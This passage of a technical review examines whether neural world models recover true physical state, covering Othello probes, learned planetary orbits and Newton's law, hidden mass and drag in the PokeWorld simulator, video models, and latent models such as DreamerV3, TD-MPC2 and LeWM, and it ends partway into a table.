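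The trained networks merge different boards more when the boards have the same legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. The other four networks had the same kind of gap. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board with the right set of legal moves. This is a natural shortcut, because training on next moves in random games rewards knowing which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap on the line, but that evidence is weaker. The three middle positions share their legal moves, but they are also closer to one another than the other pairs are, so a network that merely confused neighbours would also produce the gap.

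Vafa and colleagues tested whether the scores predict how well a network learns three more natural tasks: judging which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether black has more along the edges. Next-move training improved all five networks on all three tasks. The transformer's accuracy on the first task rose from 75% to 96%, although its probe scores suggest that training had not helped it.

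Vafa and colleagues also report a strong correlation between accuracy on these tasks and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), giving values of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 without signs. Recomputing the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives the same sizes to within rounding, but with negative signs, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse. Most of the negative correlation comes from the untrained RNN, whose D-IB of 0.99 gives it a ratio of about 23, while no other network's ratio reaches 5. R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy, at roughly 0.5 to 0.8. Respecting state therefore does seem to go with better transfer, but the evidence for this is the correlation with R-IB alone, not the published one.

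The scores also depend on how much fine-tuning the networks get. With ten Othello examples, the transformer scored 0.86 for R-IB and 0.36 for D-IB, and with 500 it scored 0.58 and 0.85. Fine-tuning also changes the network being tested. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that methods that do this, including the inductive bias probe, can be systematically misleading, and cites a supernova simulation where they showed high accuracy. That kind of error would make a network look better than it is, so it would not explain a failure.

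### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

For the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with one to ten planets each. A training sequence lists the coordinates of the star and planets at intervals of either a week or six months. The coordinates run from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and each axis has 7,000 bins, each with its own token. The transformer had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predicted positions had an R-squared above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

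The inductive bias probe used 100 synthetic tasks, each a random linear function of the Newtonian state, with 100 examples per task. The network's results were far from the 45-degree line. It made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force. In one experiment, they used the eight planets of our solar system and labelled 1% of the points on each orbit with the force vector. The model predicted the vectors at the other points poorly. In another experiment, it had to predict only the strength of the force, and they used many more systems, each with one star and one planet. They trained it on 9,000 of these systems, plus two labelled points from each of 1,000 test systems.

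They used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit the predicted force strengths. They gave the search the true masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r, so it could have found Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². They ran it on five random samples of the test points and got five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When they used the oracle's predictions instead, the search found Newton's law all five times.

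The experiment is good evidence that the network did not learn Newton's law, but it doesn't show that the network learned five other laws. Vafa and colleagues say the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample, but all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes one function. If that function were a short law, the search should have found it each time. The five different answers suggest that no short formula fits well, and that the search picked whichever one best fit each sample. Three of the five formulas stay between 0.54 and 1 whatever the masses, so they are little more than constants.

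### Does a planet's mass leave a trace?

A star of mass M pulls on a planet of mass m with a force of GMm/r², where G is the gravitational constant and r is the distance between them. The planet's acceleration is this force divided by m, or GM/r², so m cancels. If the star doesn't move, a planet ten times as heavy that starts with the same position and velocity follows the same orbit under ten times the force.

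A real star recoils slightly as a planet orbits it, and this motion reveals the planet's mass. But according to the appendix of Vafa and colleagues' paper, their simulated planets have between a ten-millionth and a thousandth of the Sun's mass, and the simulation leaves out the pull of planets on one another. Jupiter, near the top of this range, moves the Sun by only about 0.005 AU, a third of the width of one bin. For most planets in the data, the recorded positions therefore contain almost no information about mass. The strength of the force cannot be determined from positions like these, even with more of them.

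This makes the comparison with the oracle unfair, because the oracle received the masses as part of the true state. The two labelled points on each test orbit partly correct this, since multiplying a labelled force by r² gives GMm, which is constant over the orbit. But to use this, the network has to memorise a separate constant for each of 1,000 orbits during fine-tuning, which has little to do with having learned mechanics.

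Identifiability therefore explains only part of the failure. A network that had learned everything except the planet's mass should predict an average force proportional to M/r². None of the five formulas has this form, and only two contain r.

The force vectors are better evidence, because Vafa and colleagues rescaled them so that the largest on each orbit had length 1. This removes both masses, leaving the direction of the Sun and a length that varies little on a nearly circular orbit (by about 7% for the Earth). The task was therefore close to finding the direction from the planet to the Sun, and the network's input included both positions.

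Vafa and colleagues also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, between 0.0001 and 0.01 times the Sun's, and recorded both bodies' motion around their common centre of mass. The masses can be worked out from this data, because the ratio of the bodies' distances from the centre gives the ratio of their masses, and the size and period of the orbit give the sum. The results were nearly the same as before, and the symbolic regression returned m₁/eʳ.

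That rules out strict non-identifiability as the whole explanation, but the masses were still hard to measure because such light bodies orbit slowly. Two bodies 21 AU apart with a total mass of 0.01 Suns take about 960 years to complete an orbit, and a sequence of 500 weekly positions covers less than ten years. In that time, gravity bends their relative path by about 0.04 AU, or three bins.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, used very similar data and separately scored the direction of the predicted force, which does not depend on mass. After fine-tuning on 25 labelled points per orbit, an ordinary next-token network had an average cosine of 0.34 between the predicted and true directions, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. The best of nine variants reached 0.54. It used coordinates relative to the star and an extra training objective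 about how its representation changes over time. Each variant was trained only once, but these results, like those from the rescaled vectors, suggest that missing masses are not the main problem.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test of three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models 450 positions from one orbit and the force at ten of these, without saying that the numbers were forces, and the models had to fill in the rest. The models didn't need to know the masses here either, because force times r² is constant along an orbit. Two labelled points in the paper's sample prompt give 0.02118 and 0.02119. Most of the models' answers were still poor.

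### A poor map of space

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way coordinates enter the network. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training as an unrelated random vector, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues took the transformer that Vafa's team had released and fitted a linear probe from these vectors to the true coordinates. The R-squared was 0.86 on both axes. At that accuracy a circular orbit turns into four fuzzy clouds, one per quadrant, with the order of the points inside each cloud largely lost. (More training data and fewer bins both improve the map.)

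A poor map of where the bins lie could also explain much of the result on the linear tasks. If the state variables enter those tasks in AU and solar masses, the planet's coordinates, which run into the tens, outweigh everything else, and its mass contributes almost nothing. In that case, the network mainly had to output a weighted sum of coordinates from its input. With 100 examples and 7,000 bins per axis, most bins never appear in fine-tuning, so the network has to use its map to place a new bin between two it has seen. Its poor score may therefore be due more to its input format than to its knowledge of gravity.

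Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as plain numbers, which makes a learned map unnecessary. But with these inputs, small errors build up when a network feeds its forecasts back in, and the predicted planet soon falls into the Sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training trained the networks to correct these errors. With the right amount of noise, they forecast better than token-based networks at every size of training set. Without noise, token-based networks could do better when data were plentiful, which probably explains why Vafa and colleagues found that tokens worked better.

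### Two positions or a hundred

Even with a good map, the networks did not represent forces precisely. That changed when Liu and colleagues cut the context length, the number of past positions a network can use. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (GM r(t)/|r(t)|³) Δt²

where r is now the vector from the Sun to the planet. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one adds the Sun's pull. Two positions are enough for this, so a network that receives only two has to compute something like the last term. A network with 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse through them and continue along it.

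Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both the force and the parameters of the ellipse (the lengths of its two half-axes and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation). With a context length of two, the probes scored about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. With a context length of 100, they scored about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The scores shifted gradually at context lengths in between.

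The networks with longer contexts also forecast better, although their representations were less Newtonian. Anyone who chose between these networks by forecast error would therefore have chosen one that represented the orbit as an ellipse.

The reason is noise in the positions. Liu and colleagues use positions 0.2 time units apart, and the noise level that worked best had a standard deviation of 0.1. A speed calculated from two consecutive positions is therefore off by about 0.7, while the planets' typical speed is about 1. Averaging over a hundred positions removes most of this error.

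The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* concludes that the key is a few simple assumptions that match the physical world, not more data or larger models. The experiment supports this for the choice between ellipse and force, since only the shorter context produced the force. But setting the context to exactly two amounts to telling the network that the law concerns acceleration. A researcher who didn't already know the law would have no reason to pick two, and the forecasts would have counted against it.

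Two features of the experiment limit the comparison with the original study. Liu and colleagues fixed GM at 1 and used a single planet, so the "force" in their data depends only on position and the difficulty with masses does not arise. They also tested their networks with probes and did not fine-tune them on new tasks, so it is still unknown whether the two-position network would pass the original transfer test.

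### Are the ellipse and the force the same knowledge?

The ellipse network isn't necessarily wrong, because an ellipse and the planet's place on it can carry the same information as the planet's position and velocity. For one planet moving in a plane around a fixed Sun of known mass, either description takes four numbers: two each for position and velocity, or one each for the ellipse's size, elongation and orientation and the planet's place on it. If you know which way round the planet is going, you can calculate either set from the other. Astronomers use both descriptions, and both give the same forecast for all time because Kepler's laws determine how the planet moves along the ellipse.

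The two networks differ under the linear standard of recovery, because the force is not a linear function of the ellipse parameters. If the standard also allows nonlinear translations, a network that encodes the ellipse and the planet's position on it has recovered the true state, and two-body data cannot show that anything is missing.

The inductive bias probe can also depend on which of several equivalent representations a network uses. The orbit tasks were linear in position, velocity and mass, so they favour a network that stores those variables over one that stores an equivalent ellipse. Vafa and colleagues present the probe as insensitive to this choice, which is true of the coin-flip tasks because they depend only on whether two states are equal.

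A test can tell the two apart only if it makes the planet leave its ellipse, most simply with a sudden push. Suppose a planet circles the Sun at distance 1 and speed 1, in units where GM = 1, and a push raises its speed to 1.2. Under Newton's law, it moves onto an ellipse that extends to a distance of about 2.6. Two time steps later, a two-position network has only positions from the new orbit in its input, while a network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions still has 98 from the old circle.

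A third body is a harder test because its pull continually changes the planet's ellipse, whereas in Newton's description it only adds another force. Changing the force law would test how a network's knowledge is organised. If the pull no longer falls off exactly as 1/r², orbits generally no longer close, and knowing about ellipses helps little. A network that computes forces would also be wrong at first, but it would only have to relearn how the pull depends on distance. Liu and colleagues' data contain none of these cases.

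In the nearest experiment with an extra body, Christou and colleagues added a second planet that exerted no force on the first. The first planet's true orbit stayed the same, but the ordinary network's mean squared error in predicting it rose from 5.5 to 197 square AU. The error of a network that used coordinates relative to the star rose from 0.7 to 5.0, about the same as assuming that the planet stands still. The error would not have risen for a network that worked out the star's pull on each planet separately. However, the training data never contained more than one planet, so the layout of the input was also new. Forecasts recovered when the researchers ran the network on each planet alone with the star, but this built in their own assumption that planets don't affect one another.

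They also used linear probes to look for acceleration inside four of their networks, without changing the networks. All four probes did about as badly as always guessing zero, even though the best network's forecast error was less than a third of the worst's. Adding true forces as a training target did not reliably improve the forecasts. The average error rose from 1.1 to 4.9 square AU, but the three training runs varied so much that the increase may be due to chance.

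In *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026), networks learned to predict accelerations in systems of five bodies with one kind of force at a time: gravity, drag, springs or the Lorentz force on moving charges. They were then tested on several forces at once, in systems of three to five bodies. All of them did well on single forces, but their errors rose substantially with two and further with three or four. The paper's own architecture performed best. Forces add, so a network that had learned each law separately would only have needed to sum them. These networks trained directly on accelerations, so they could not rely on fitting ellipses, but most of them still did not learn the laws in a form they could recombine.

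## Objects with hidden mass, drag and stiffness: is what can be read also used?

The simulated planets' positions revealed almost nothing about their masses, so the network's failure to predict forces was partly due to the data. A fair test requires first measuring how much the data reveal about each hidden variable. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with PokeWorld, a simulated two-dimensional arena in which a robot finger pushes a disc. The disc always looks the same, but its mass, drag and contact stiffness change from episode to episode. The researchers trained world models on these episodes, then measured how well a probe could read each parameter from a model. They separately measured how much the model's forecasts depended on each parameter, and the two measures often disagreed.

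### Where each parameter leaves a trace

The disc's velocity **v** follows

m d**v**/dt = **f**_c − γm**v** + **f**_w, with **f**_c = k d^(3/2) **n**

where m is the mass, γ the drag coefficient, k the stiffness, and **f**_w the force from the walls. The contact force **f**_c grows with the overlap d between finger and disc and points along **n**, at right angles to the surface of contact.

When the disc glides freely, only the drag term remains and the mass cancels. The speed then decays as |**v**(t)| = |**v**(0)|e^(−γt), so a glide reveals drag but not mass. Drag ranges from 0.5 to 4. In 16 time steps (0.8 seconds), a disc that starts at speed 1 travels 0.66 units at the lowest drag and 0.24 at the highest. Mass determines how much a given push changes the velocity. Stiffness determines the height and duration of the force peak at impact but has little effect on the motion afterward.

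At each step the simulator records a small greyscale image, the finger's position and velocity, the forces on the finger (called touch), and the commanded force.

### Recovery, readout and forecast dependence

To test how well each parameter can be estimated from the data, Tan and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 16-step windows of raw observations. Its R-squared on new episodes is the recovery reference. On windows that include contact, with all sensors, the reference was 0.71 for mass, 0.78 for stiffness and 0.41 for drag. The drag value is low because these windows rarely contain a free glide. On pure glides, images alone gave 0.99 for drag. The reference is not an upper limit, since probes estimated all three parameters more accurately from a world model trained with the true parameters as extra targets.

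Next, they froze each trained world model and fitted a linear probe to its internal state at the end of the same windows. If the probe does far worse than the reference, the available information is not easy to read from that state, though it may still be there in another form.

They measured forecast dependence as a ratio of two slopes:

S = (change in the forecast per unit of the parameter) / (change in the true outcome per unit of the parameter)

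Both slopes come from regressions that hold the starting state and the other parameters fixed. S is 1 if the forecast changes with the parameter as the physics does, 0 if it does not change with the parameter, and negative if it changes in the wrong direction.

A stricter version starts from one state and applies two action sequences, such as a push and no force. The simulator replays both to give the true effect of the push, and S compares how the predicted and true effects vary with the parameter. A separate error score divides the sum of squared errors in the predicted effects by the sum of squared true effects. It is 0 for perfect predictions and 1 for a model that always predicts no effect.

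### Touch as an input and as a target

The world models resemble the LeJEPA networks described earlier. An encoder turns each step into an embedding (a list of numbers), a transformer summarises the history, and small output networks called heads predict the embedding 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. Some models also predict the raw touch or finger readings. The models in the table shared training data and differed only in their inputs and targets.

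| Inputs, besides actions | Prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Embedding | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger, touch | Embedding | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Embedding, finger | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Images | Embedding, touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images | Embedding, finger, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Images, finger, touch | Embedding, finger, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
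| *Recovery reference, all sensors* | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

A model that received touch but didn't have to predict it had no readable trace of stiffness. A model that had to predict touch without receiving it scored 0.43 on the stiffness readout, and one that did both scored 0.50. The touch-prediction loss normally weights steps with contact four times as heavily as other steps. As Tan and colleagues lowered that weight from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the stiffness readout fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the steady decline is good evidence that predicting contact forces is what makes stiffness readable.

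The 0.43 is well above the recovery reference for stiffness from images and actions, which was −0.03. The estimator behind that reference received only the disc's trajectory, extracted from the images after removing the finger. The world model received the whole image, and the stiffness information probably came from how the finger met the disc and bounced off it. A low reference can therefore mean that the estimator's input left out information that was in the data.

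Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, found that training targets had a similar effect with a simulated robot arm. When a model was trained only to predict future embeddings, a probe's estimates of the gripper's rotation had a correlation of at most 0.11 with the true values. Adding the robot's state as a training target raised the correlation to 0.98. That increase is unsurprising because the model was trained to output the state, but it shows that the encoder could extract the rotation from the images.

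### Predicting further ahead

Tan and colleagues also varied how far ahead image-only models predicted. With a strong regulariser (the term that keeps the embeddings Gaussian), a model that predicted only the next step had a readout of 0.05 for the disc's position and 0.11 for its velocity. Adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised these to 0.90 and 0.35. A model with three prediction heads, all for the next step and with the same total weight in the loss, reached only 0.34 and 0.18, so the gain came mostly from the longer horizon.

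The size of the effect depends on the regulariser. With a weaker one, position was already at 0.85 under next-step prediction and rose to 0.99, while velocity rose from 0.30 to 0.64. The velocity result is more consistent because a disc's speed barely affects its position one step later but greatly affects it after sixteen.

### Drag that probes miss and forecasts follow

From the model with every input and target, probes read drag at only 0.12 on contact windows. On pure glides they did much better, though still well below the reference. Yet its forecasts of how far a gliding disc would travel in 16 steps fell with drag at almost exactly the true rate, with S = 1.04. (They were somewhat too short overall.)

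The model's design suggests why. Its forecast is a linear function of its internal state plus a term for the actions, so the state must contain something close to the distance the disc will travel. That distance depends on both speed and drag. For example, a disc with speed 1 and drag 4 travels 0.24 units in 16 steps, and so does one with speed 0.36 and drag 0.5. To get drag from the distance, a probe would have to do something like divide the distance by the speed, which a linear probe cannot do. Nonlinear probes didn't find drag on contact windows either, but they also missed mass in models where linear probes found some information about it, so their failure is weak evidence that drag was absent.

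Another model showed the opposite pattern. Tan and colleagues gave it extra training targets in which each parameter appears linearly. For drag, the target was the change in the logarithm of the speed over four steps, which equals −0.2γ. On the same glides, a probe read drag from this model almost perfectly, but the model predicted that discs with more drag would travel further. Someone who checked only the probe would have concluded that the model understood drag very well.

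The slope of 1.04 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the recent frames of a glide show the disc slowing down, and a network can extend that trend without treating drag as a lasting property of the disc. A harder test starts the forecast while the finger is still pushing the disc and then withdraws the finger, so the recent frames show no glide to extend. In this test, the same model's slopes were −0.01, −0.03 and −0.06 in three training runs. A model given the true parameters reached 0.55, so the test can detect dependence on drag.

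### What does a push do to a heavier disc?

The six models in the table of inputs and targets forecast 4 and 16 steps ahead by adding a term for the history to a term for the future actions. Two forecasts from the same state have the same history term, so the predicted effect of a push, which is the difference between them, cannot depend on information about mass in the history. Tan and colleagues therefore trained three models, including the one with the extra linear targets, with heads that can combine history and actions freely. These models also received the disc's position and velocity. The test compares 16 steps of pushing a nearly stationary disc with 16 steps of no commanded force.

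| Measurement for mass | Ordinary targets | Extra linear targets | True parameters supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| S, recorded actions | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| S, push against no force | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Error in the push's effect | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The extra targets raised the readout of mass nearly fivefold, but the predicted effect of a push varied with mass at less than a quarter of the true rate, and the error didn't fall. For stiffness, the readout and the predictions' dependence on it were much closer (0.83 and 0.72 with the extra targets), because the model has to predict peak force itself.

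All three models were poor at predicting the effects of pushes. Guessing the average effect every time gives an error of 0.51, lower than any of theirs, although that average came from examples of this test and the models had not trained on such examples. Even with the exact mass, the forecasts were not good.

To find out what limited the forecasts' accuracy, Tan and colleagues froze the models and trained new heads on examples of pushes. On the model with the extra targets, a head trained to predict future embeddings had an error of 0.34, and supplying the true parameters lowered it only to 0.33. A head trained directly on the effect of the push had an error of 0.19. They conclude that the head's objective limits accuracy more than the content of the representation does.

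The new objective was enough to improve accuracy, but making the predictions depend on mass required the extra targets as well. On the model with ordinary targets, the new objective lowered the error just as much, from 0.33 to 0.19, but S remained near zero at 0.06. On the model with the extra targets, S rose from 0.18 to 0.60. A model's error in predicting the effects of actions can therefore fall a great deal even if its predictions don't depend on a variable that matters.

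Readout is also a poor guide to whether a model is useful for planning. In *JEPA-x*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to plan for a simulated robot. Training one to output the physical state raised the readout of an object's position from 0.978 to 0.991, but the success rate stayed at about 54% and multi-step forecasts drifted as much as before. Another method required forecasts made from images to also match embeddings of the future physical state. This raised the success rate to 78%, while the position readout stayed at 0.978.

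### Why a good predictor can drop a variable

The forecast y that minimises expected squared error is the average outcome given the model's internal state h. Suppose a hidden parameter θ has two equally likely values, which shift that average up or down by δ. A model that ignores θ then pays an extra error of δ². In general the cost of ignoring it is

E[Var(E[y | h, θ] | h)]

which is how much the expected outcome varies with θ among situations that the model treats as the same. Because the cost grows with the square, a variable with a tenth of the influence on the forecast is worth only a hundredth as much.

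Ignoring drag causes much larger errors when predicting further ahead. Suppose a disc is gliding at speed 1, with the lowest and highest drag equally likely. After one step it has travelled 0.049 or 0.045 units, and predicting the average gives a mean squared error of about 0.000004. After sixteen steps it has travelled 0.66 or 0.24 units, and the error is 0.044, roughly 10,000 times as large. The models' loss is computed on embeddings rather than distances, so the actual ratio will differ. Tan and colleagues explain the stiffness result in the same way, saying that stiffness barely changes the expected future image but strongly affects the expected peak in touch.

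These models also learn their own targets. Wen and colleagues point out that an encoder and predictor trained together can settle on whatever is easy to predict. An encoder that receives touch can leave the force peaks out of its embedding, and then the model never has to predict them. This probably explains why supplying touch as an input did not help with stiffness. Squared error isn't the only cause either, since the readouts of the three parameters hardly changed when Tan and colleagues replaced it with a Gaussian likelihood, which also rewards a model for accurately estimating the uncertainty of its forecast.

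For the convergence question, it matters whether a variable has a small effect on the targets or none. If it has none, a perfect predictor doesn't need it, and using more data or a larger model creates no incentive to represent it. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) makes this argument using the smallest summary of the past that still allows optimal prediction. A model that already predicts almost optimally gains nothing by keeping distinctions that this summary omits. If the effect is small but real, as with stiffness and motion in PokeWorld, a perfect predictor does need the variable. A larger model might learn it eventually, but doing so improves prediction only slightly, and the improvement may come late in training. Adding a sensor to the targets or predicting further ahead directly increases how much learning the variable improves prediction.

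### Force on a real robot

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison of inputs and targets on RH20T, a collection of recordings from real robot arms with cameras and force sensors at the wrist. They trained on 2,947 episodes from one arm and tested on 12 new tasks. A probe could read the current force from an untrained network with a score of 0.91, because force was one of the network's inputs. Ordinary training, with only embeddings as targets, removed this information, and the score fell to −0.16, worse than guessing the mean. When the targets also included force, the score stayed at 0.88.

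When the model received force as an input and was also trained to predict it, the readout of force 0.4 seconds ahead scored 0.47, about the same as a network trained directly on the raw sensor history. The same setup had scored 0.40 with 800 training episodes. When the model was not trained to predict force, the score was below zero with either amount of data.

Only part of the PokeWorld result carried over to the robot. In the simulator, stiffness could still be read from a model that predicted touch from images alone, but on the robot, a model that predicted force without receiving it as input scored −0.21 for current force. Force is also a measured signal, so the robot experiment tests whether training preserves an input, not whether the model learns hidden properties such as mass, for which the recordings have no labels.

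PokeWorld is two-dimensional and has three hidden parameters, and the models have about five million parameters each. The readouts also depend on training settings. In single runs, changing only the regulariser's weight moved the stiffness readout from 0.13 to 0.57. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that more of the physics may be readable in larger models without special targets.

### Changing the physics inside video models

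Large video models contain readable physical variables. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examined V-JEPA 2, which learns to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2, which reconstructs the hidden pixels. Speed and acceleration were readable from the early layers. The direction of motion became readable about a third of the way through, at the same depth where probes could first tell physically possible videos from impossible ones. In V-JEPA 2, blocking attention between nearby patches and moments at that depth cut the readout of direction from 0.97 to 0.14, while the model's accuracy at classifying still images hardly changed.

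They then tried to alter the direction by editing the model's activations. Editing along a single probe's axis did little, but editing along the axes of 20 probes, each fitted to what the previous ones had left over, reduced the average error relative to a chosen target direction from 82.9 degrees to 11.9. A separate probe trained on other videos measured this error, so the edit changed more than the readings of the probes used to make it. The researchers did not test whether it changed a forecast.

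Brodjian and colleagues found that a probe could read the state of a scene from their models' activations, but the directions it found didn't control the models' predictions. The models received views of two moving discs as a single row of 128 pixels and predicted the next row. A linear probe read the discs' positions and velocities at 0.87. When the researchers edited the activations so that the probe read a new position exactly, the predicted picture didn't move. Even at the best strength, such edits reduced the error in the picture by only 4%. A network that translated the true state directly into activations reduced it by 66%, so the models could produce the right picture.

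Another version of the experiment rendered each frame from a different viewpoint, which the model received only after it had computed its internal state, so that one state had to work for every possible view. With eight pixels, this raised the score of edits made with the linear probe from 0.21 to 0.55, on a scale where −1 means a match with the original picture and 1 means a match with the edited one. The gain was smaller with 128 pixels. These results fit the argument about targets, since a state that has to support more predictions has to keep more information about the true state.

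In video generators, the layers that are easiest to read may not be the ones that matter most for the output. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) could best tell plausible from implausible videos using the middle and later layers of three generators, but adding noise to early layers usually reduced the plausibility of new videos more. This evidence is fairly weak because noise in an early layer passes through all the later ones, and because the researchers used their own probes to judge the damage.

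Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, tested whether what probes read affects the output. They read speed, momentum and the strength of gravity from three video generators with 5 to 14 billion parameters, far larger than the PokeWorld models. Adding a probe's direction back into the activations could reverse the way a ball rolled in the generated video. In this case, what could be read was also used, but the test covered only the rolling direction.

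No comparable edit exists for mass, but in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether video generators respond to changes in it. They gave nine generators pairs of scenes that differed in one respect, such as an object's mass, which can change without altering the opening frame. The generators responded weakly, and often in the wrong parts of the scene. They also did badly on the original scenes, so the weak response cannot be attributed to mass alone. One of the nine was the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, from which Kneifl and colleagues had read momentum.

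## Pendulums and carts: do learned dynamics follow the real ones?

Unlike the disc's mass and drag in PokeWorld, which stay fixed for a whole episode, a pendulum's angle and speed change at every step, and a model has to follow them. Many agents plan with models that predict such changes in a latent space, made up of the network's internal codes, instead of in images. Researchers usually judge these models by the reward the agent earns. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tests whether three widely used latent models also correctly predict how a simple system moves.

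### Encode then predict, or step then encode

Let f be the true rule that turns a state s and an action a into the next state. The model has an encoder, which turns observations into a code, and a learned rule f̂, which predicts the next code. Write r(s) for the code that the encoder produces when the true state is s. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call the model faithful if

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a

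r(s) ≠ r(s′) whenever s ≠ s′

Under the first condition, encoding the present state and predicting the next code must give the same result as letting the real system take a step and encoding its new state. The second condition requires different states to have different codes. This standard is weaker than linear recovery because the codes can use any coordinates.

In each time step, a cart on a frictionless track changes position in proportion to its speed and changes speed in proportion to the force on it. An encoder that keeps only the position fails the first condition, because two carts at the same place with different speeds get the same code now but different codes at the next step. An encoder that keeps only the speed meets the first condition perfectly, since the next speed depends only on the present speed and the force. But it fails the second condition, because its codes contain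 no information about where the cart is.

To measure the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider start a model at the beginning of an episode, give it the recorded actions and let it run on its own predictions for H steps. Latent rollout consistency (LRC) compares the predicted code ẑ with the code z of what really happened. Their formula simplifies to

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ|z − ẑ|² / Σ|z − z̄|²

where the sums run over episodes and z̄ is the average code at step H. LRC is therefore an R-squared, given as a percentage. The speed-only encoder could score 100%, because a model that has thrown away most of the state can be very easy to predict. They therefore also fit nonlinear probes to the codes to check whether the true state can be read from them.

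In *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?*, Wang (2026) found that a network built to conserve its own energy-like quantity kept it nearly constant on simulated orbits, but the quantity didn't match the true energy and angular momentum. To address this, Wang decodes each predicted state into physical coordinates and calculates the true energy from those.

### Good control with poor rollouts

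Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of model. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards, while TD-MPC2 predicts rewards without reconstructing observations. LeWM, a LeJEPA-style model that Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LeWorldModel*, learns only to predict its next embedding. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum, to swing up a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), and to bring the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher). The state is only three numbers for the pendulum, five for CartPole and six for Reacher. The researchers trained each model with four random seeds per task, once on images and once on the true state, and tested it on 1,000 episodes of random actions.

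The table gives results for CartPole. Velocity error is a probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe fitted to shuffled data.

| Model and input | LRC after 10 steps | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95% | 2% |
| DreamerV3, images | 64% | 10% |
| DreamerV3, images and true velocity | 38% | 8% |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97% | 1% |
| TD-MPC2, images | 30% | 11% |
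| TD-MPC2, images and true velocity | 81% | 2% |
| LeWM, true state | 100% | 1% |
| LeWM, images | 97% | 10% |
| LeWM, images and true velocity | 100% | 1% |

Given images, TD-MPC2 produced very poor rollouts, but its controller still solved the task. The controller replans at every step and normally predicts only three steps ahead, using a learned estimate for reward beyond that, so errors at step 30 have little effect on it. LeWM, by contrast, had a ten-step score of 97% from images, but a planner using it earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when given the true state. Over 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time, the decoded predictions of all three image-based models drifted away from the real motion.

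Given the true state on CartPole, LeWM solved the task and still scored 99.9% after 30 steps, and its codes contained the velocities almost exactly. The paper's abstract is therefore too broad in saying that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. The evidence of unfaithful dynamics is much stronger for models that learn from images.

### Speed and scrambled coordinates

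Across the three tasks, the probes' errors were mostly between 0 and 7% for positions and between 3 and 22% for velocities. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, so the model has to work out speed by comparing frames. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider supplied the true velocities at the start of each rollout, TD-MPC2 and LeWM improved. DreamerV3 did not, possibly because it used the velocities when encoding observations but not when predicting.

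Missing velocities explain only part of the gap. A version of TD-MPC2 that received one frame and the true velocities scored 80% after ten steps and 5% after thirty. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore tested whether the gap also arises because an image is a complicated function of the state. They replaced the images with the full CartPole state, scrambled by a fixed invertible network of one to three layers. LeWM's planner solved the task with one layer, which mixed the state linearly, but failed with two, where the scrambling first became nonlinear.

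These inputs contained all the necessary information. Because the faithfulness condition allows any coordinates, a model could have met it by keeping the scrambled state and learning the dynamics in those coordinates. The failure therefore came from how the network learned, or from what a network of that size could represent, rather than from a lack of identifiability.

### Which test catches which fault?

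Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested their metrics on errors they introduced deliberately. They used a planner to control CartPole with the true simulator as its model, and added increasing amounts of noise to either the simulator's predictions or the encoder.

| Planted fault | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | LRC | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
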